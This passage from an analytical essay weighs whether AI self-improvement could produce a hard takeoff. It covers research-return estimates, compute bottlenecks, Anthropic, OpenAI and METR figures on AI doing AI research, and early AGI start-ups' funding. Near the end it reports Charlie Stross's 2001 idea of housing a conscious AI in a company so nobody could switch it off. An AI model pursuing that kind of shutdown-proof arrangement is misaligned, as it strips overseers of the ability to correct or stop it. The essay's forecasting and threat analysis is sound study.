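|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times the last | 25 years |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 times the last | 7.7 years |
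| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 times the last | 4.8 years |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | 0.77 times the last | 4.0 years |
| Logic-puzzle (satisfiability) solvers | 3.5 | 0.61 times the last | 2.5 years |

Computer vision is the closest of these to current AI, and its central estimate gives a takeoff that accelerates but lasts nearly five years. Epoch AI's range of 0.8 to 2.4 corresponds to takeoffs lasting from 25 years down to three. The true uncertainty is wider, because Epoch AI measured research effort by counting people who had published in the field, and those researchers may have become more or less productive over time. It also measured how much computing power developers needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power each one needs to run.

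Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is about 1 to 4. They start from the computer-vision figure and raise it to account for improvements it leaves out, such as adjusting a model after its main training and enabling it to do things that earlier models couldn't. They suggest that accounting for each of these could double r. Raising the estimate is reasonable, but the sizes of the increases are rough judgements, and at the low end of the range progress would not accelerate.

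They also expect the first doubling to be short, since a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human ones, and they use a month for illustration. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days, and any number of them would fit into three months, which is a hard takeoff. If r is 0.7, progress slows down, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Ten doublings then take about 54 months, the same as in the accelerating example that started with a one-year doubling, but the fastest progress comes at the start instead of the end.

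No value of r above zero can last forever, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of computers can do. Eth and Davidson argue that AI at the human level would be far from that limit. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning a profession. In early 2025, developers were using close to 10²⁶ to train the largest models. If both figures are right, training could become about a hundred times more efficient, or between six and seven doublings, before it matched the brain. Nobody has shown that the brain is as efficient as a learner can be.

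### Thinking without experiments

All these estimates come from periods when researchers were also getting more computing power. AI researchers spend much of that power on experiments, such as training a small model to see whether a new method works. If AI multiplied the amount of thinking but computing power stayed the same, there might be no way to test most of the resulting ideas.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally at first, and the amount of thinking then rises a hundredfold while the number of experiments stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, useful research rises about 35-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and with an elasticity of zero it doesn't rise at all.

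Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that much depends on whether this number is above or below 1. If it is below 1, the supply of computing caps research effort. Algorithms could then improve explosively only if each advance made the next proportional gain easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this unlikely, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

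To estimate the elasticity, they gathered wages, staff numbers, computing use and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that can replace people with computers will do so when wages rise relative to the price of computing, so they measured how strongly the companies' mix of staff and computing responded to prices. Two versions of the calculation gave contradictory answers. One gave 2.58, which would mean that more thinking could largely replace experiments. The other gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

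The two versions conflict because they count different things as the input. The version that gives 2.58 counts raw computing. Its price fell steeply compared with wages, and the companies bought much more of it, as we would expect if computing can replace people. The version that gives about zero counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive compared with wages, even though computing got cheaper. The companies still kept shifting their spending towards computing, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments.

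Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The data for raw computing are better. But if that version were correct, allowing for the size of the largest models should not change the result, and it changes it enormously. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs only 10%. The two sources may define the categories differently. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, the result would barely change, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the result could be badly wrong,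 especially for large experiments.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why a shortage of computing power might not stop progress. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers might also design better experiments, stop uninformative ones early, or turn to methods that need little computing power.

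The two models disagree about whether greater efficiency allows more useful experiments. If an experiment of fixed size remains useful, doubling efficiency doubles the number of experiments. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest AI models, doubling efficiency makes both bigger, and the number of experiments stays the same, as Whitfill and Wu point out in describing their second version. Small experiments also help only if AI gets better at drawing conclusions from them than people already are. This is uncertain, and we can't determine it from wage and price data from before 2025.

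Running many AI researchers at once also doesn't speed up steps that depend on earlier results. Eth and Davidson ignore this effect in their projections, though they expect AI systems to coordinate better than people. The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 Epoch AI report that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI does all the research (cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026).

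*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer growth model that separates two ways better AI can help. It can do more research per unit of computing, or it can take over tasks that only people could do before. The distinction matters because even a thousand AI researchers have to wait for a person if they can't do one essential task. But the model by design leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training, so it doesn't resolve the conflict that Whitfill and Wu found.

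### An estimate for 2026

Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and six coauthors released their paper in July 2026 and revised it that September. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up by itself if no more people or computers were added. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and treat it separately from whether AI can do all of the research. In their models, progress could slow down even if AI did all of the research.

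Their main model is a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Its strength is the product of three quantities:

strength = return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is above 1. The first is the return to research, which the paper sets at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level) have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of algorithms on capability, which the paper sets at 6.5, measured on Epoch AI's capability index. The third is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index, and it has to be at least 15% for the product to exceed 1.

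If algorithms become three times as efficient, AI gains about seven points on the index. But keeping up the pace then takes three times as much research effort, so the seven-point gain has to triple that effort. If each point adds 15%, compounded, seven points nearly triple it.

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence for this last quantity, so they made a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. The researchers think even this is very likely too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and engineers' work is only part of research.

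At 9% per point, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort a little less than twofold. Added staff and computers still have to supply the rest of the threefold increase, so the loop is just over half as strong as it would need to be to keep up the pace without them. If developers stopped adding staff and computers, each doubling of efficiency would take up to a third longer than the last.

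This calculation is a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun by September 2026, but modest changes to its assumptions would reverse the answer. The 9% is an average, and the authors think the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those would have been worth 19%, well above the threshold. If engineers had exaggerated the gain and it was only twofold over those eight points, each would have been worth 9% again.

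The return to research is uncertain too. The paper lists another estimate, covering every stage of AI development, in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold would lower the threshold to about 7%, which would mean the loop already sustains itself. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than the paper assumes, each unit of it has achieved less, and the threshold should be higher. Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI can do, called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

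Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration either. If AI can improve only some of the processes that training needs, the others soon limit progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Such agents could produce a spurt of progress that ends once the easy improvements are gone. Some better algorithms also help mainly in very large training runs, so their benefits would run out if computing power stopped growing.

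An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI may improve fastest at work that a computer can easily check, such as making a program run faster, and this could speed up AI research without making AI much better at most other jobs. Algorithms might then improve faster and faster while the rest of the economy changed little. By the definition used here, this would not be a takeoff until the gains spread to AI's other abilities.

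Money could partly make up for a weak feedback loop through algorithms. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computers, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger loops through the economy to be slower than the one through algorithms. A takeoff that depended on these larger loops would have to wait for new chip factories and power supplies, so it would be unlikely to happen within weeks.

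Even a loop that passed the threshold might begin slowly. If each index point made research 20% more productive, about twice the present estimate, and nobody added staff or computers, algorithms would still take about three years or more to become a thousand times as efficient, compared with a little over six years at the current pace. Achieving that gain within months would require either a much faster start or a return that kept growing as AI improved.

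## What measurements of AI doing AI research show

When Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about self-improvement, AI did too little AI research for anyone to measure. By late 2026, two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published figures on how much of their research they gave to AI systems, and METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much faster its models were improving as a result. Most of the published figures measure how much work AI does or how well it does particular tasks, and only a few measure how fast AI is improving, which is what Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about.

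### How much of the work AI does

The first detailed figures appeared in June 2026, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic took both figures from its own records and reported no outside check. It also said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

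Some of the extra code did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer overseeing it guessed that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they probably brought the next model less than four years closer, since Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

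In September the company published a broader measure. According to Globaia, an organisation that charts trends in AI, Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to fixing broken training runs, and gave each kind a monthly rating for how much of it Claude did. The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 4 AI "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, 12% in May and 26% in August, and no part of the work reached level 5.

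Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. Claude's ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task gave the same rating only 35% of the time. So Claude seems to be no worse a judge than the staff, but the distinction between helping with a task and leading it is unclear, and the 26% could easily be quite inaccurate. But a constant bias towards high ratings would not explain the rise since February.

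The rise looks steep partly because of what Anthropic chose to measure. An office that replaced its typewriters with computers over six months would show a similar rise in computer use, but it wouldn't get nearly 26 times as much work done.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of work by agents (AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps) for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on a hopeless approach counts as much as a day it spends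 solving the problem. OpenAI made all these measurements itself and called them preliminary.

Both companies seem to be at about the third of Yudkowsky's five stages, with AI doing a significant share of the work. That fits his forecast of slow progress followed by fast progress, but it fits Goertzel's forecast of a long period of teaching equally well. It would also fit Hanson's forecast, since he never doubted that machines would take over human jobs.

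### Set goals and open questions

Anthropic tests every new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

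Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up in real training, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Comparing models with each other is fairer, since they all faced the same test, and it shows very rapid progress at improving AI code. Improving code against such a test is a modern version of Yudkowsky's second stage, since people still supply the measure of success.

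Research is harder to test when it has no clear measure of progress. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the agents made less progress on the underlying problem than their score suggests.

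Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It chose 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

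Agents did worse in an outside test of whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges may have been hard to satisfy with answers that differed from their own. Still, they were experts who knew the problem, whereas Anthropic relied on Claude to judge several of its own tests.

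OpenAI's figures also show that its agents still often needed people. Over six months, someone stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. The writer Ramez Naam concluded in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that the length of the real research tasks AI could handle at OpenAI had stayed flat. OpenAI reported that success rates rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, which is hard to reconcile with a completely flat trend. But it used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, so its rates may not describe the messiest work.

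This evidence gives some support to Goertzel, though it doesn't show how long AI will need people to guide it. Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than it seems, because big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Hanson used the same premise to argue against a sudden takeoff, but a company can also hand thousands of small improvements to thousands of agents. If Hanson was right about how research works, research may be easier to automate than Yudkowsky's picture of rare, deep insights suggests.

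### How output can leap while progress does not

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks applies to these figures too. If AI makes a share f of a project s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to gains of 8-fold (like the increase in Anthropic's code), 12-fold, and 52-fold (like the gain on Anthropic's training-code test).

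| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if AI does it 8 times faster | 12 times faster | 52 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 7.7 | 14.6 |

If AI helps with half of the work, speeding up that half 52-fold instead of 8-fold only slightly reduces the total time. Extending the 8-fold speedup to 80% of the work saves much more time. A developer can therefore truthfully report a large jump in output per task while its models improve at nearly the old rate.

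Anthropic and OpenAI have both run into bottlenecks. At Anthropic, people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, so review became a bottleneck. Staff working with Claude also came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. It reported a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its supply of computing power had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to AI alone.

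The bottom row of the table is more worrying than the others. With 52-fold help, going from 25% to 50% of the work adds less than one to the overall gain, but going from 80% to 95% adds ten. Progress could therefore speed up modestly for years and then much more sharply, if AI eventually learned to do the parts that people now do. Yudkowsky's phrase "sharp snaps and bottlenecks" describes this pattern fairly well, although he was thinking of a program rewriting itself, not a company where work waits for review.

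### Whether progress has sped up

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For several years it had doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold on the old trend. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year.

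This acceleration is real, but it is weak evidence that AI was improving itself. METR noticed signs of it in 2024, when Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. The commentary predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. If so, developers had sped up progress by moving money into a new kind of training, which they can do only until the money runs out.

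Just as AI began to do much more of the research, METR ran short of tasks that were hard enough. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, so models with horizons of 20 and 50 hours might get nearly the same score.

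Epoch AI's capability index has no such ceiling yet, because Epoch can add harder tests. The best score on it rose steadily from 2024 to September 2026, at about 14 to 16 points a year. That steady rise was the best evidence against an accelerating loop, but the evidence looked weaker by November, when Globaia put the best model at 174. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score had risen by an average of about 19 points a year since then. A single high score may be luck, and Epoch's recalculations can move older scores by a few points.

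These scores cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic also estimated how much AI was speeding up its own research, and said in a public document in August that the gain was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version of that document. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall figure above two plausible.

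METR's staff saw the private version while working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They also interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR judged Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

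The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Scores on it rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The internal models matter a good deal here. With only the public models, one could still argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, as Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

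When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. That figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the leaders in 2025, because some of its rapid rise would then have been catching up. It is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests. The ratio doesn't show whether Anthropic was catching up or pulling away with models that nobody outside could use. Catching up would fit Hanson's account, in which followers catch up by learning from leaders, while pulling away would be an early sign of the local takeoff that Yudkowsky feared.

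METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, mainly by assisting researchers, while other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, calculated from these figures that AI's contribution alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

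Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model reported a much bigger effect on their own work. They said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. There is good reason to doubt such answers. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. But even if the employees are right, the overall gain could still be 1.7-fold. By Amdahl's law, this would be the result if AI made about 45% of the work that progress depends on 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

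A few months earlier, employees using an older model had reported a gain half as large. If the polls were three or four months apart and the models improved at 29 points a year, reported productivity rose by 7 to 10% per point. That is close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, and below the 15% at which they thought acceleration would sustain itself.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He also wrote that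 many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The assessment is still better evidence than a company's account of itself, and it weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that no self-improvement loop had begun. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

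### What a hard takeoff would look like in the figures

METR's figures are consistent with two possibilities. AI may have given Anthropic a single boost, in which case its models will keep improving at about twice the old rate, or each gain may speed up the next, in which case the rate will keep rising. When the AI Futures Project put those figures into its own model, it projected two years' worth of progress in 2027 if the pace holds steady and four to five years' worth if it keeps rising, according to Globaia. All six of the project's forecasters expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They called the analysis highly preliminary.

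Norman, Landes and Waterman pointed out in an analysis for Scheme that a one-time jump fits the data equally well. They expect superintelligence in about 2030 if one bigger training run caused the jump and the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5. METR's conclusion about training compute counts somewhat against a bigger training run as the cause, but it doesn't rule out other one-time causes.

A forecast that AI will soon automate long research projects need not assume that progress will speed up, though such forecasts are often mistaken for evidence of acceleration. In a paper of 28 September 2026 on a possible intelligence explosion, 22 researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating research projects of several months by the middle of 2028. A steady trend in time horizons leads to about the same date. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, six doublings of 129 days each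 would bring the time horizon to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, in May 2028. For the forecast to hold, the trend would have to continue far beyond anything METR can measure and carry over from tidy test tasks to real research.

The acceleration that METR found also came before takeoff as defined here. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". A soft takeoff could follow if progress continued at its present pace, but a hard takeoff would require much faster progress.

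Epoch AI's index can give a rough idea of how much faster AI would have to improve. The best score rose 52 points, from 122 to 174, in the 44 months between March 2023 and November 2026. Nobody knows how many points separate human-level AI from AI far beyond it. If the gap is another 52 points, AI would have to gain 104 points a year to close it in six months, about three and a half times the rate METR measured at Anthropic. Gains that took a year before October 2025 would have to come every seven or eight weeks.

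Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. At that rate, a takeoff of a few months could happen one model at a time, if each were a large enough advance on the last. Yudkowsky's takeoff of days would require the AI to improve without waiting for a training run.

A strong sign that a hard takeoff had begun would be several measurements in a row, each showing faster AI progress than the last, without a matching increase in staff or computing power. A single fast quarter would not be enough, since a new training method or a large purchase of chips could produce one. The measurements would have to cover internal models as well as public ones. AI would also have to be getting better at choosing research questions and judging results, because otherwise the gains might be limited to tasks that a computer can check.

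People outside AI companies have fewer signs to watch. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows. But the price would also rise if ordinary customers wanted more AI, so a higher price could only support evidence from inside the companies.

The same measurements could also count against a hard takeoff. If Claude led most of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027 but the models were still improving at about twice the old rate, giving Claude more of the work would have added very little speed. The bottlenecks that Thorstad described would be the most likely explanation.

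## How companies weigh a change that could make them irrelevant

The measurements of late 2026 did not show that a takeoff had begun, so AI companies, their investors and their customers could still choose how to act before one. The first people to face this choice ran small start-ups around 2000 and had to ask investors for money to build something that might make money useless if it worked as well as they hoped.

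### Webmind and its successor

Ben Goertzel and five co-founders set out to create and sell the world's first truly intelligent computer program. Goertzel (2001) described the attempt in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a week after their company, Webmind, closed on 2 April 2001. One founder's family provided the seed money in early 1998, which was enough for about three months. Nobody expected to finish a thinking machine in that time, so the founders planned to use parts of the unfinished program to predict the financial markets from the news and live on the income.

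The predictor sold slowly, and the AI took longer than Goertzel had projected. A newspaper column about the company brought in cash from wealthy readers, and a friend's loan kept the company going until a small Chicago venture capital firm invested. More than once, money reached the bank a couple of hours before the pay cheques went out.

Goertzel thought a few of the early investors understood the project. Most of the others invested because the founders seemed clever and the internet boom was at its height. A partner in the Chicago firm recommended Webmind as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because investors would be incredibly rich if the program worked and could tell people about an interesting swindle if it failed. The pitch left out the possibility that the program would work so well that being rich no longer mattered.

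Webmind failed for ordinary reasons. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, a June 2001 post to the SL4 list, Goertzel (2001) wrote that the company had never had a credible business model. In 1999 it had switched from financial prediction to tools for managing information on the internet, because investors valued financial funds at twice their earnings and internet companies, as he put it, at infinity times theirs. That advantage disappeared when the boom ended. The software also ran too slowly because the team had built it on a Java framework that never performed well enough.

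Goertzel was writing to raise money for a new company, Cognitive Bioscience, which would sell software for analysing the activity of genes and proteins. He asked for investments from $1,000 to $1 million. He said $100,000 would pay six engineers in Brazil for six months, and $1 million would make the company profitable within about a year. He forecast revenue of $20 million to $80 million or more in 2003. He planned to use the profits to fund increasingly ambitious work on what he called "real AI".

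Goertzel had also set up a nonprofit institute for people who preferred to donate to pure AI research, but his early enquiries suggested that the company would raise money much more easily. He therefore pursued general AI through a product for biologists. He explained to SL4 readers how the product would help pay for the Singularity, but did not say what their shares would be worth afterwards.

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed what would persuade an investor to back UberTool, an imaginary firm that plans to dominate nearly every industry. Hanson noted that the gains would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. Yudkowsky said he would be highly sceptical if the firm talked about discounted cash flows and returns on investment, because people who really believed in UberTool wouldn't act that way. This test has limited use, since founders who believe they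 are about to transform the world still have to pay their engineers, and investors ask for forecasts whatever the founders believe.

### Yudkowsky's nonprofit

Yudkowsky tried to avoid the problem by not taking investment. In January 2002, a member of the Extropians list said venture capitalists would want to know how an AI company could bring in revenue within six months. Yudkowsky replied that six months was enough to produce a toy program that led nowhere near general AI. He gave this as one of the main reasons, perhaps the main one, why the Singularity Institute was a nonprofit. He argued that an investor with voting control could order the researchers to simplify their design so it could be sold, and they would then never build a general AI. A nonprofit could accept useful by-products without having to aim for them.

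In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had given other reasons for avoiding venture capital. A start-up would take too long and had a 90% chance of failing. Investors would probably insist on keeping the code secret, which would leave the project with ten paid developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers. He also doubted they would accept a company whose aim was to "bring about the end of the human condition", with any profit as a side effect.

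The plan still relied heavily on other people's profits. Its main steps were:

1. A small paid team and many volunteers write the core of an AI system and give it away.
2. The system helps programmers find mistakes and write software more cheaply. Yudkowsky put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, so he thought the savings would be enough to make businesses adopt it.
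3. Those businesses improve the system for their own purposes and buy faster computers to run it. Their demand helps chip makers pay for new factories, whose cost kept doubling.
4. The institute turns the best version into a seed AI. If its own machines are too weak, it quietly rents a supercomputer for a few days, for a couple of million dollars.

The plan didn't require any business to consider whether it would soon be irrelevant. Each could follow its ordinary interests without believing in the Singularity or even hearing of it. Yudkowsky hoped for chief executives who didn't object to using AI, and for supercomputer suppliers who would either believe in the project or choose to overlook it. After founding the institute in July 2000, he added a note that it might not need an industry, because a private team might be able to build the seed AI with fewer resources. He kept the industrial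 strategy as a fallback.

The second and third steps resemble what happened in the 2020s. Programmers were among the heaviest users of AI, and demand for AI funded large numbers of chips. But the companies that sold AI also trained the most capable systems. Yudkowsky had expected commercial users to support a charity that would take the last step, and he did not plan for the last step itself to be a commercial product.

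Being a nonprofit didn't remove the problem of control either. Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was a board of funders who liked the idea of the Singularity but lost their nerve when the AI was ready to run. He wanted staff contracts to let the engineers leave together and take the code to a new institute. By 2004 he had changed his mind about the main danger, writing that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligent machines and that someone had to work out how to make an AI friendly before anyone built one that improved itself. On that view, a board that stops the engineers might be what is needed.

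### What investors would get

People who worked on general AI had trouble explaining what it would earn. Anders Sandberg, a regular contributor to the Extropians list, remarked that general AI paid less than working for Microsoft. In December 2004, Justin Corwin, who was connected with the AI company A2I2, posted an essay to SL4 about what he thought investors were really asking, "what is AI good for". He admitted that he couldn't defend AI research to someone mainly interested in money.

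Corwin thought any conservative estimate of AI's value depended on three conditions. AI would have to affect the economy before it changed everything else, people would need a fairly stable period in which to sell it, and its developers would have to keep control of it. He considered the third shaky, because governments might step in, rivals might make the same discoveries, and thieves might copy the software. His best guess was that AI would advance through a series of plateaus. Along the way, businesses would start using it for decisions that were too general or expensive for ordinary software but did not need a person. He expected this to be the best period for making money, but he didn't know how long it would last.

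Yudkowsky replied that Corwin had left out recursive self-improvement. There could be "a nice little decade when AI makes money" if AI improved only as fast as people built better computers, but not if an AI passed the point where it could improve itself rapidly. Commercial success might even end such a period. In one of his examples, an AI earns a billion dollars, the directors buy it a new supercomputer, and the AI takes off.

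Corwin has been more accurate about the timing so far. By 2026, AI companies had been selling their products to much of the world for several years without a takeoff, so AI did make money for a period. Yudkowsky had not said how likely it was that there would be no such period, and his supercomputer example is still relevant because developers do spend their income on larger machines. He also warned Corwin that founders who keep arguing with investors come to think mainly about whether AI will be profitable and forget to ask whether people will survive it. This seems likely enough, though a nonprofit's founders also have to persuade donors.

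Members of the Extropians list had already compared companies to superhuman minds, and in December 2001 the novelist Charlie Stross pointed out that companies might also be useful legal bodies for AIs. A limited company can own property, give orders to companies it owns shares in, and act on instructions according to its charter. A friend of his ran a business that set up companies in bulk, using existing companies as the directors' secretary and treasurer for new ones. Stross asked whether a company's constitution could require it to carry out instructions written as computer code. He suggested that any conscious AI should run as software owned by a company, so that nobody could switch it off as a mere program. If this worked, a company could continue to exist after all its staff had stopped being useful to it.

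In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), J. Storrs Hall thought strong AI, meaning AI with general human-like ability, would most likely appear first in corporate management, with the military the next most likely place. He expected less capable AI to be good enough for most other profitable work. He estimated that a good decision-maker was worth at least a million dollars to a corporation, and that a million-dollar machine would reach any given level of computing power about ten years before a $1,000 one. He worried that companies would program such an AI to compete first and consider ethics later, and that their legal duties to shareholders might require this.

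The most advanced uses of AI in 2026 were in programming and research, not management, so they don't fit Hall's prediction well. But Hall's worry about competition doesn't depend on where AI appears first, and it is closer to the difficulty companies now face.

### Why a hard takeoff can drop out of the decision

An example with invented figures shows how an investor might reason. Suppose he has 100 to invest in an AI company. In a soft takeoff, the investment will be worth 150, while cash will still be worth 100. In a hard takeoff, both will be worthless, either because nobody needs money any more or because nobody is alive to spend it. The investor believes that one or the other will happen and that he can't affect which.

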